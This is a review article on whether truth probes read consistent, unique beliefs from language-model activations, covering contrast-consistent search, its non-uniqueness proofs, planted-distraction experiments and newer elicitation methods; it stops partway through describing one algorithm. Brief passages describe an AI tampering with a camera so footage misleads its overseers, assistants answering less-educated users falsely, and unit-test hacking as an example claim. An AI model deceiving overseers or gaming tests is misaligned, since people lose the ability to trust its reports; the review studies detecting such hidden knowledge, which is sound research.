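# Are the Beliefs Probed in Language Models Consistent and Unique? A Review of the Evidence

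## What it would mean for a probe to find a model's belief

Belief probing tries to determine, from the numbers inside a large language model, which claims the model takes to be true. A large language model is a neural network that receives a text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment (token) that might come next. Given "The city of Paris is in", a good model assigns a high probability to "France". Researchers have built small classifiers that separate true sentences from false ones using only the model's internal state, often with high accuracy. But these classifiers often fail on reworded sentences or new topics, and classifiers for quite different properties can fit the same sentences equally well. Researchers still dispute whether such failures show that models have no settled beliefs or only that the classifiers are poor instruments.

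### Activations, probes and AUROC

A model first splits "The city of Paris is in France." into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers. At each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier tokens into later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's list separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The lists at every layer are the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model studied in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token at each. Information flows only forward through the sentence, so the activations over "Paris" cannot draw on the later word "France", while those over the closing full stop can draw on everything before it. Poulis and colleagues,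 like several groups before them, therefore use the activations over the last token.

A probe is a separate, much smaller model that receives these activations and never sees the text. The usual kind is linear:

p(x) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations for the statement x, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the products, adds b, and squashes the total into a value p between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers run many sentences with known truth values through the language model. They leave the model unchanged and adjust w and b until p is near 1 for the true sentences and near 0 for the false ones. Geometrically, w is an arrow in the space of activations, called the truth direction, and the probe measures how far along it a statement lies.

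Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also compute the arrow without fitting, by subtracting the average activation of the false sentences from the average activation of the true ones. This arrow can point in a different direction from the fitted w, even on the same data.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares probing with brain research in which scientists train classifiers on scans to decode what a person's brain represents at a given moment. Unlike in a brain, researchers can read every neuron in a language model exactly. The paper also cites a probe at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B that classified test statements as true or false with 94% accuracy.

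Many studies score a probe by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. If a test set has two true statements and two false ones, there are four true–false pairs, and AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the true statement has the higher score. A perfect probe gets 1, and one that scores statements at random gets about 0.5.

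To rank almost every pair of true and false sentences the wrong way round, and so score an AUROC near 0, a probe needs information that separates true from false. Reversing the sign of w turns an AUROC of 0 into 1 but leaves an AUROC of 0.5 unchanged. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but this reversed ranking disappeared in the middle layers of the same model. Marks and Tegmark had earlier suggested a feature that would produce such a reversed ranking, a close association between the two names. When the names are closely associated, the plain sentence is true and the negated one is false.

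### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Asking a model a question may not reveal its belief, because its output may not match what it has worked out internally. Marks and Tegmark point to an experiment in which assistants gave more false answers after reading that the user had little education. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the general problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond by using a predictor to forecast camera footage and choosing actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the camera. The predictor could forecast the misleading footage only if its internal computation reflected the tampering, so the information is there even though the footage does not show it. One remedy is to train a "reporter" to answer questions from the predictor's internal state, using cases simple enough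 for people to label. Christiano and colleagues object that a reporter that translates what the predictor has inferred would give the same answers in all such cases as one that works out what a human would conclude from the footage. Their answers would differ only where humans cannot tell what happened, and people cannot label those cases.

In the abstract of a talk that Gerlach posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Christiano argues that eliciting a model's knowledge in the "straightforward" cases, where there is little doubt about what the model knows, would go much of the way towards safe deployment. He does not ask for a complete list of the model's beliefs.

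### Statement truth and answer correctness

Probing studies use two targets that are easy to confuse. In work on statement truth, the researcher gives the model a finished sentence, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the label records whether it is true. In work on answer correctness, the researcher asks "What country is Paris in?", the model writes an answer, and the label records whether that answer is right. Poulis and colleagues distinguish their own work from research on answer correctness. Marks and Tegmark also exclude answer correctness, because a question followed by "France" has no truth value on their definition. They also exclude compliance with instructions, as when a prompt requests a wrong answer and "Paris is in Egypt" follows.

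Answer correctness is a step further from belief, because the label depends partly on how the researchers sampled the model's answers. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the model answers each question six times, once by taking the most likely tokens and five times by random sampling, and the probe learns to predict whether any of the six will be correct. As the paper notes, this label records whether the model can produce a correct answer under that procedure. It does not show that the model knows the fact.

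A hybrid design trains the probe on the true answer even where the model's own answer is wrong. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained probes to predict the first digit of the correct sum, and they often succeeded even when the model went on to write a wrong one. This could mean that the model had hidden knowledge of the right answer, or the probe may have read the two numbers from the activations and learned to add them. If the probe was doing the addition, it should succeed wherever the two numbers are decodable, but it reached high accuracy only in deeper layers. This is evidence against the second explanation, although the paper does not claim that the probes recover a clean representation of the right answer.

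The two targets overlap. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on plain factual statements generalized to multiple-choice questions and to judging summaries. But a probe can fail on one target and succeed on the other, so it matters which one a study used.

### Four standards for a belief representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a direction that seems to represent truth belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four are matters of degree, and the better a representation does on them, the more useful it is to speak of belief.

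Accuracy means that the probe's outputs are mostly right on claims that the model should have got right, given its training data. A probe meets this standard if it puts "Paris is in France" near 1 and "Paris is in Egypt" near 0, and does the same across a large set of such sentences. It fails if its outputs for true and false sentences overlap almost completely. Herrmann and Levinstein use truth as the standard, where a philosopher might have used reasonableness, partly because truth is easier to check and partly because true beliefs would help explain why models perform so well. But accuracy can only be tested on sentences with settled labels, which rules out "humans have free will" and most of the questions for which one would like a belief detector. On the sentences that remain, truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being believed by most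 Westerners. A probe that tracked either of these properties would score just as well.

Coherence requires a probe's outputs for related sentences to fit together logically. If "Paris is in France" comes out near 1, "Paris is not in France" should come out near 0. Herrmann and Levinstein require the same probe to work on logical combinations of sentences, so it should give "Paris is in France and Proust was French" a sensible value, and the same value when the two halves change places. Coherence can be checked without knowing which sentences are true. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so the probabilities of the two claims should sum to 1. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) builds on this idea. It trains a probe without labels by requiring confident, opposite outputs for the two halves of a contrast pair, which is one question completed in two opposite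 ways. But Herrmann and Levinstein argue that many properties besides truth are coherent in the same sense, such as "believed by most Westerners".

Neither people nor models can be expected to be perfectly coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence under the formal theory it applies, and treats departures from coherence as something to measure.

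Herrmann and Levinstein use "uniformity" to mean that one decoding rule works across subjects. The direction that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Egypt" should also separate true from false claims about plants or numbers. If the model stores truth along the same line but reverses the sign for another subject, they count that as a different rule. Marks and Tegmark found such a reversal in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, where true and false sentences of the form "x is larger than y" separated in one direction and those of the form "x is smaller than y" in the opposite one. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the two kinds of sentence shared a direction, as uniformity requires. Uniformity is the most pragmatic of the standards because it depends on the tools researchers have. A representation that now looks scattered could meet the standard if they had a theory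 of which layer to probe for which kind of sentence.

Finally, the model has to use the representation to produce its output. To test this, a researcher asks the model whether "Paris is in France" is true, pushes the activations along the probe's direction towards falsity, and checks whether the model's verdict moves towards "false". If it does not, the direction may carry information about truth without affecting the output. Marks and Tegmark ran this test on the 13-billion-parameter model, using directions derived from city sentences on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The direction found by subtracting averages moved the verdict on false statements 77% of the way to the verdict on true ones, and the verdict on true statements 90% of the way to the verdict on false ones. A direction found by ordinary fitting moved them 13% and 19% of the way, although the two probes classified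 the Spanish statements about equally well.

Showing that a model uses a direction does not show that the direction represents truth either. Marks and Tegmark also derived a direction from texts that made no factual claims and differed only in how probable their last token was. This direction still moved the verdicts by 70% and 54%, perhaps because true Spanish translations also tend to be probable text.

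This is why Herrmann and Levinstein want the standards applied together. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) did this in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* and reached a fairly favourable verdict. They found strong accuracy and reliable effects of intervention in large models. Coherence was moderate, and the truth directions held across domains when the training data were diverse.

### Inconsistent and non-unique readings

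A reading of a model's beliefs is inconsistent when it fails coherence or uniformity, so that the output changes with wording, topic or context although the truth of the claim does not. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested the effect of context by placing other sentences before the one they probed. The probes generally responded to context, as they should when a premise supports or contradicts the statement. But the output often also changed in response to sentences that should have made no difference, and only these changes are inconsistent. Inaccurate readings can still be consistent, as they would be if a model held firm but false beliefs about French geography.

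Readings are non-unique when two or more probes meet the standards equally well on the available evidence but disagree about some further claim. A probe for truth and a probe for what most Westerners believe agree about Paris but disagree wherever most Westerners are mistaken. Christiano and colleagues' two reporters likewise agree on the available evidence and disagree elsewhere. A probe can therefore be fully consistent and still be one of several candidates that we can't tell apart using the data.

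### How to read the failures

*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives two possible explanations if even the best set of probes gives incoherent or indecisive outputs for some claims. Either the model "does not have beliefs" about those claims, or the probes did not find the right internal heuristics.

On the no-belief reading, the failures occur because the model has no determinate belief to find, so there is no single fact about whether, for example, it takes Paris to be in France. People often link this view with Murray Shanahan's remark that a bare-bones model "does not really know anything", but in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) he rejects a reductionist reading of that remark and ties the idea of belief to behaviour. If the no-belief reading is right, probe results should remain inconsistent however good the probes become, and the model's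 answers about the same claims should be unstable too.

On the weak-method reading, the model has definite beliefs, but current methods miss or misread them. If so, training probes on better data or choosing a better layer should reduce the inconsistencies without any change to the model, and rival probes should come to agree.

On the relative-belief reading, beliefs are determinate only relative to a context, a simulated character or a domain. Its defenders first have to say who the believer is. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, asks whether it is the base model, the model together with a prompt, or a whole conversation, and whether one model might host several agents with different beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare running instances of a model with personas as candidates for a mind. If this reading is right, a model's outputs should be consistent within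 a context, and inconsistencies should appear when the context changes. For example, a model playing a confused traveller who thinks Paris is in Belgium should say so however the question is worded, and should place Paris in France again once it stops playing the character.

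## What can be proved about searching for truth by consistency

Training an ordinary truth probe requires labels, which people cannot supply for questions that nobody can settle. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels by using CCS, a method that looks for a probe with confident, opposite outputs on the two halves of each contrast pair. They expected few features of a language model other than truth to fit this pattern. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) then proved that every possible set of answers can do equally well on the quantity CCS minimizes.

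### How contrast-consistent search works

In the contrast pair "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻), exactly one text is true. Other tasks can use different endings, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. The researcher records the model's activations at the last token of each text.

These activations differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that detected only the last word would give opposite outputs on every pair. Burns and colleagues therefore normalize the "Yes" and "No" texts separately, subtracting each group's average activations from those of every text in the group. Suppose that each text has only one activation, and that it is 7 for "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 1 for the "No" version. For "Is 22+59=237?" it is 5 with "Yes" and 3 with "No". The averages are 6 for "Yes" and 2 for "No", so the first pair becomes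 (+1, −1) and the second (−1, +1). This removes the average difference between "Yes" and "No" but keeps the difference between the two questions.

Training then adjusts the weights of a linear probe p, which receives the normalized activations, to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two outputs sum to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every input. The second term, the confidence loss, penalizes this because it is small only if at least one of the two outputs is close to 0.

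The trained probe gives two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", namely p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). CCS averages them:

p̃(q) = ½ [p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)]

Questions with p̃ above 0.5 go into one group and the rest into another, but the loss does not determine which group is "Yes". Burns and colleagues tried both options on the test questions and kept the more accurate one, which requires labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, similarly choose the sign that gives the higher AUROC. Burns and colleagues also describe a way to choose without labels. If two statements land in opposite groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The group that this joint statement lands in is the false group. This works only if the model can handle conjunctions.

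Most of the accuracy of CCS seems to come from the contrast pairs rather than the consistency loss. In 2022, Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the datasets. Across the other five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for choosing the answer to which the model itself gave the higher probability, after correcting for any general preference for one answer. A probe trained with labels scored 83.7%. A simpler method with no consistency loss subtracts the normalized activations of each "No" text from those of its "Yes" partner and uses the direction along which these differences vary most. It scored 70.1%.

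### Why any set of answers can score equally well

The problem is already visible in the loss for a single question.

| Output for "Yes" text | Output for "No" text | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The loss penalizes a probe for being undecided, as in the third row, and for accepting both answers, as in the fourth, but it is the same for "yes" as for "no". Since the total loss is an average over questions, the probe can switch its answer to any question without changing the total. For example, the right answers to "Are cats mammals?", "Is Paris in Egypt?" and "Is 22+59=237?" are yes, no and no, but all eight combinations of answers have a loss of 0.01. With 600 questions, 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations have the same loss.

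Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem makes this general. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. It could be the correct answer, or whether the question mentions an animal, or the result of a coin toss. Then there is a probe that has the lowest possible loss and whose averaged prediction is exactly h. The proof is to write the probe down:

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The consistency loss is [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0. The confidence loss is min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}², which is also 0 because either h(q) or 1 − h(q) is 0. Neither loss can be lower than 0. The averaged prediction is ½ [h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))] = h(q), as claimed.

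Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues prove a second theorem for outputs in between. Take any probe p, and let f(q) be 1 if p̃(q) is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Let g be any other set of answers. Then there is a probe p′ that has the same loss as p but gives the answers g. To build it, go through the questions one by one. Where f and g agree, keep p's outputs. Where they disagree, replace each output v with 1 − v. In symbols:

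p′(x^±) = p(x^±) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)], where a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a

The replacement does not affect the consistency loss, because p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1 only changes sign before it is squared. It can affect the confidence loss. Outputs of (0.9, 0.2) cost 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, but after the replacement they are (0.1, 0.8) and cost 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The difference arises because the original confidence loss falls when an output is near 0 but not when one is near 1. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prove the theorem for a symmetrized version:

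min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²

With this version, both pairs of outputs have a loss of 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues give another reason for the change. Under the original loss, a probe that had to give the same output for every text would do best by outputting 0.4, and there is no good reason to prefer 0.4 to 0.6.

The conclusion holds even without this correction, because swapping the two outputs, so that (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.2, 0.9), also reverses the answer and leaves both terms of the original loss unchanged.

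### What linear probes can express

The theorems show that these probes exist as mathematical functions. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems do not show that a linear probe can compute these functions from a model's activations, or that training would find them. This limitation matters because Burns and colleagues made a claim about the features that a language model actually has.

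A probe that detected whether the question mentions an animal would have a high consistency loss, because both halves of a contrast pair mention the same animals and would get the same output. To reach a low loss, the probe must detect a property that flips with the ending, such as "mentions an animal and ends in Yes, or mentions none and ends in No". A model may not represent such a contrived property as a direction.

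With few examples, a linear probe may be able to fit almost any set of answers consistently. Schouten and colleagues show that a linear probe without the constant b is perfectly consistent exactly when w·h⁺ = −w·h⁻, where h⁺ and h⁻ are the normalized activations of the two halves of a pair. Suppose we also choose the answer to each question, by setting w·h⁺ to some positive number for "yes" or some negative number for "no". Each pair then gives two equations, so 600 pairs give 1,200, while a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 4,096 weights. If no text's original activations are a weighted sum of the others', a solution exists for every set of answers except all "yes" and all "no", which are impossible because the normalized activations of each half add up to zero. Multiplying all the weights by a large enough number then brings the loss as close to zero as we like.

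Schouten and Bloem (2025) point out in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* that such small datasets are common in probing. Burns and colleagues used more data in their main experiments. For most datasets they had 600 training questions, each worded in about nine ways, which makes some 5,400 pairs and 10,800 equations. A probe with 4,096 weights could not satisfy that many equations for every set of answers. But they also found that CCS often did well with very little data, sometimes after training on a single pair. The loss on so few pairs can hardly have distinguished truth from the alternatives, so something else must have favoured truth.

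Many of the accidental solutions would also fail on new questions. A researcher can detect this without labels by checking whether the probe still gives opposite outputs on unseen pairs. But a probe would pass this check if it tracked some other property that the model represents and that differs between the two halves of a pair.

Schouten and Bloem found a likely case in COPA, a dataset of questions about causes and effects. In one item, a man cuts in front of the speaker in a long line, and the two possible effects are "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him". They changed the search to return a ranked list of directions instead of a single probe, and applied it to Llama-2-7B. The top direction seemed to separate unpleasant answers from pleasant ones. The second predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs. They identified the first direction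 by reading the examples with the most extreme scores, so "pleasantness" is their interpretation. Whatever that direction represents, it was more consistent across the pairs than the one that predicted the answers.

### What decides between the candidates

If many probes have a low loss, the one that training finds depends on the starting weights, the training procedure, the wording of the prompts and the model itself. Schouten and Bloem measured some of these effects. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% across 30 runs that differed only in their starting weights.

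They also removed each term of the loss in turn, on five datasets where CCS had averaged between 87% and 100% accuracy. Average accuracy was still between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss, but fell to between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss. They had expected the confidence loss only to stop the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input, but when they blocked that solution by other means, accuracy without the confidence loss stayed low. They found that the confidence loss also favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. CCS therefore tends to find salient features, including truth when truth is salient. Farquhar and colleagues could make it find something else by adding a distracting feature to the prompts.

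According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns proposed a remedy: list all the features that behave like truth, then pick out the model's knowledge, on the assumption that the list would be short. They doubt it would be short, because superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people are all useful for predicting internet text, and a model may represent all of them.

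Another remedy is to add more logical requirements, for example that a conjunction is true only if both parts are. This would exclude the coin toss and the animal rule, but it would be less effective at excluding the beliefs of a simulated person, which can be as coherent as the model's own. An astronomer who thinks that the Sun orbits the Earth can still use "and" and "not" correctly. Farquhar and colleagues conjecture that future methods will have this problem too, but their theorems cover only the CCS loss. They compare the problem to an earlier result in machine learning, that without supervision one apparently cannot identify which separate factors produced a set of data.

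A later algorithm, described in *Unsupervised Elicitation* by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, searches for a set of true/false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. They report results competitive with training on human labels for common misconceptions, mathematics and judgements of helpfulness. Random labels would fail the second condition, but labels for any other concept that the model understands could meet it. Canavan and colleagues tested a related algorithm that needs less computation, alongside CCS and other methods, and found that most of the methods still followed the most salient feature. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed where the methods would be most useful, because people would have no labels to check the answers against.

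The two theorems hold whether or not a language model has beliefs, because neither proof uses any fact about the model. Finding that different probes have the same CCS loss is therefore not evidence that models lack beliefs. It does show that a low CCS loss is not enough to identify a belief, even if the model has one.

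## Experiments that plant a distracting feature

The proof that other probes can match truth on the CCS loss does not show which probe training will find. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added a feature unrelated to the right answer to the prompts, then checked whether the probes picked up that feature or the right answer. They used T5-11B, which has 11 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training); T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions; and Chinchilla-70B, which has 70 billion parameters.

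Besides CCS, Farquhar and colleagues tested two unsupervised methods that impose no logical requirement. Principal component analysis (PCA), the simpler method that Burns and colleagues had already tried, uses the direction along which the differences within contrast pairs vary most. K-means sorts the same differences into two clusters of nearby points. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with 50 random seeds, which for CCS meant 50 sets of starting weights.

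### Random words and Alice's opinions

In the crudest test, Farquhar and colleagues used a random word as the distraction. Each prompt contained a film review and called its sentiment "positive" in one half of the contrast pair and "negative" in the other. They added "Banana" to the end of both halves for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the rest. Without these words, all three methods (CCS, PCA and k-means) did well on Chinchilla's activations. With them, accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead. A substantial number of the CCS runs did the same, with 100% accuracy, but others did not. Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 CCS runs, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss, so these mixed results do not show which answer the original procedure would have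 returned.

It is surprising that CCS could find this feature at all, because a plain "Banana" detector would give both halves of a pair the same output. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that models represent some combinations of features as directions of their own. Suppose that one activation represents the combination of the sentiment word and the random word:

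| | Reviews with "Banana" | Reviews with "Shed" |
|---|---|---|
| "Positive" half | +1 | −1 |
| "Negative" half | −1 | +1 |

Each row averages zero, so subtracting the separate averages of the "positive" and "negative" texts changes nothing. The two halves of every pair also have opposite values, so a probe that reads this activation has a low loss, and its output depends only on whether "Banana" or "Shed" follows the review.

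Real texts rarely end in "Banana", so Farquhar and colleagues also tested a more natural distracting feature. They introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and inserted her verdict, chosen at random, after each review. The prompt then asked "What do you think?" and ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's verdict and failed to predict the sentiment of the review at every layer tested. On T5-FLAN-XXL, one mention of Alice's view had too little effect, so they repeated it several times, and most of the probes then predicted her verdict too. They suspect that training to follow instructions made this model more robust.

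Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may simply have detected whether two words match. Alice's verdict and the last word of the text are both either "positive" or "negative", so a probe that compared them would give exactly the same results. The experiment shows that the probes missed the sentiment of the reviews, but it does not show that the model represents the beliefs of a simulated person such as Alice.

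In a further experiment, the prompt implied Alice's opinion of a text only through examples. Chinchilla's prompt contained three examples of Alice choosing between two possible topics for a passage, followed by a new passage and the line "Alice says" with one of the two choices. In the altered version, Alice chose the wrong topic whenever the right one was "company", and the examples described her as an anti-capitalist who avoided the word. On new passages about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give, though they did fairly well on all other topics. PCA and k-means still gave the right topic for companies.

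This comes closer to finding a simulated character's view, but the last line of each text was about what Alice says, so a probe that gave her answer might have been tracking whether that line was true. The effect also appeared only in Chinchilla. On T5-FLAN-XXL the probes were accurate with both versions of the prompt. On T5-11B they scored only about 60% on topics other than companies, whether or not the prompt described Alice as anti-capitalist.

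Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result with the smaller model Mistral-7B, where none of the CCS probes adopted Alice's view of companies. They think her bias may be less salient in smaller models, meaning that it accounts for less of the variation in the activations. But the bias had a large effect on what Mistral-7B wrote. When the model completed the line itself, it chose the right topic for 96% of the company passages after ordinary examples and only 39% after the biased ones. For Llama-3-8B, the figure fell from 97% to 17%. The direction along which Mistral-7B's activations varied most still separated right choices from wrong ones.

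### The right answer was still in the activations

The distractions had not wiped out the information about the right answer, so these failures are not evidence for the no-belief reading. Farquhar and colleagues plotted Chinchilla's activations along the three directions of greatest variation. With the random words, the points grouped most prominently by whether the word was "Banana" or "Shed", but positive and negative reviews also formed visible groups. With Alice's stated opinion, the points split first by her verdict and then, within each group, by the sentiment of the review. In the company experiment, the points formed four clusters, one for each combination of topic and Alice's answer.

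A supervised probe, trained on the right answers, also worked well in all the experiments. Farquhar and colleagues measured its accuracy on its training examples, which overstates the accuracy of a probe with thousands of weights. Laurito and colleagues ran a better test, training on 70% of the examples and testing on the other 30%. On Mistral-7B, the supervised probe reached 94% with random words and 85% with Alice's stated opinion.

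So the models did represent the right answer, but the unsupervised methods failed to select it. They seem to have selected whichever feature was more salient. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" and "Shed" to the topic task, the right answer was more salient in Chinchilla's activations than the added words, and PCA and k-means found it. On T5-11B, every unsupervised method scored around chance on this task, although the supervised probe could find the right answer.

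This supports the weak-method reading, at least for these failures. However, the "right answer" was usually the sentiment of a review or the topic of a passage, which a model can represent without having settled beliefs about the world.

### Sensitivity to the wording of the prompt

The accuracy of these methods can also depend on the prompt when no distracting feature is planted. Farquhar and colleagues compared three prompts that a researcher might reasonably choose for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The default prompt gave a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true. The "literal" prompt first told the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt gave the same instructions but attributed the responses to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with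 the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the prompt should not make this difference if the methods detect knowledge, and that there is no principled way to choose the best prompt. The differences were less systematic on the other two models, and T5-11B mostly performed at chance.

Laurito and colleagues found many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous, and their results on the dataset varied too much to interpret. They repeated the comparison on Mistral-7B with CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false claims.

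| Accuracy on CommonClaim | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Supervised probe | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The model's own answers | 72% | 71% | 65% |

Laurito and colleagues think that prompts can make a model simulate a speaker with a different quality of knowledge, which would fit the relative-belief reading. But the literal prompt, which mentions no speaker, helped PCA as much as the professor prompt did, and neither prompt improved the model's own answers. Supervised probes did equally well with all three prompts. The extra instructions seem to have made truth more salient rather than the model better informed, although the supervised probes may have used different directions for different prompts.

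### Why CCS and PCA agree

Farquhar and colleagues counted how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer. Two unrelated methods that are each 80% accurate should agree on 68% of questions, because both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. In every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than this calculation predicts, even though CCS looks for a logical pattern that PCA ignores. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Scott Emmons, who had already worked out from Burns and colleagues' results that PCA was roughly 97–98% as effective as CCS, and so credited the contrast pairs with most of the performance.

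Laurito and colleagues show why the two methods are so similar. Let X and Y be the normalized activations of the two halves of a pair, measured along some direction. Normalization makes the average of each zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when X and Y are far from zero, which is what the confidence loss rewards. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which is what the consistency loss rewards. PCA chooses the direction with the highest variance, and so it tends to favour the same directions as CCS.

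For this reason, agreement between CCS and PCA is weak evidence that they have found the truth. Agreement among many CCS runs is no better if most runs find the same salient feature. Schouten and Bloem calculate their ranked list of directions exactly instead of training for it, so there are no runs to choose between, but a researcher must still decide which direction represents truth.

### Removing distractions by clustering

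Laurito and colleagues tried to remove the distraction before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalization, has four steps:

1. Average the activations of the two halves of each contrast pair. This should cancel whatever differs between the halves, including which one is true, and keep what they share, such as "Banana".
2. Group the averages with a clustering algorithm that does not need to know the number of clusters in advance.
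3. Normalize the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster, instead of across the whole dataset.
4. Train CCS or PCA on the result.

In the example with "Banana" and "Shed", suppose the algorithm puts reviews with "Banana" in one cluster and reviews with "Shed" in another. In the "Banana" cluster, the misleading activation is +1 for every "positive" text and −1 for every "negative" one. Subtracting the average for each type of text leaves this activation at zero everywhere, so a probe can no longer use it. Information about truth remains because the cluster contains both good and bad reviews, so the "positive" text is true for some pairs and false for others.

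The table gives average accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews for Mistral-7B.

| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS with cluster normalization | 77% | 77% |
| PCA | 51% | 68% |
| PCA with cluster normalization | 81% | 69% |
| Supervised probe | 94% | 85% |

Cluster normalization also usually improved the probes on the five other models tested, but on Phi-2 it made them worse when Alice stated her opinion. Even without normalization, Alice's opinion distracted the probes less than it had in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. Only a few of the CCS probes on Mistral-7B tracked her opinion, and most of the rest performed at chance.

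The improvement on random words is good evidence for the weak-method reading, because the model and the prompts stayed the same and only the processing of the activations changed. But cluster normalization could also remove information about truth. The tone of a film review is present in both halves of its contrast pair, so the algorithm might cluster the reviews by tone. In a cluster of favourable reviews, every "positive" text is true, and subtracting the average would erase the difference the probe needs. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the averages contain no information about the knowledge they want to find, which they say seems to hold in practice. Cluster normalization made almost no difference to the results for the three prompts on CommonClaim, where there was no planted feature to remove.

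### Searching for labels that the model can predict

A different approach is to ask for more than logical consistency. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, argue that CCS goes wrong because many salient features are consistent. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for mutually predictable labels instead of training a probe, and scores a set of labels as follows:

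U = α × (sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

The model estimates the probability of each label after reading all the other examples with their labels. The number α, initially set to 50, determines how much this predictability counts relative to contradictions.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
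- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works. There are 16 ways to label the four claims true or false. Logic rules out 12 of them, because exactly one claim in each opposing pair can be true. Two of the remaining four treat the topics differently, for example by favouring honesty but also hacking, and are harder to predict from a single idea of harmlessness. The other two are the expected labels and their exact reverse. The CCS loss could not distinguish between these two, but the model has learned what "harmless" means and gives the expected labels a higher probability.

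With thousands of examples there are too many combinations to check, so ICM builds up the labels gradually:

1. It gives a few examples, typically eight, random labels and resolves any contradictions among them.
2. It picks another example, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model considers most likely given the rest.
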